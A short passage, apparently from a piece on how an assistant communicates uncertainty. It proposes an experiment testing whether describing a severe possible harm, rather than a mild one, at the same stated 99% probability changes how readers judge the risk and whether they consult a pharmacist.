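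Describing the harm might change how readers judge the probability. A reader who learns that a mistake could be fatal may doubt the 99% or conclude that the danger is more likely than the assistant says. Researchers could test this by showing people the same claim with the same probability, but describing the possible harm to some as a mild headache and to others as a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If the format works, people told of the more serious harm should be more willing to call a pharmacist but no less confident that the answer is right.
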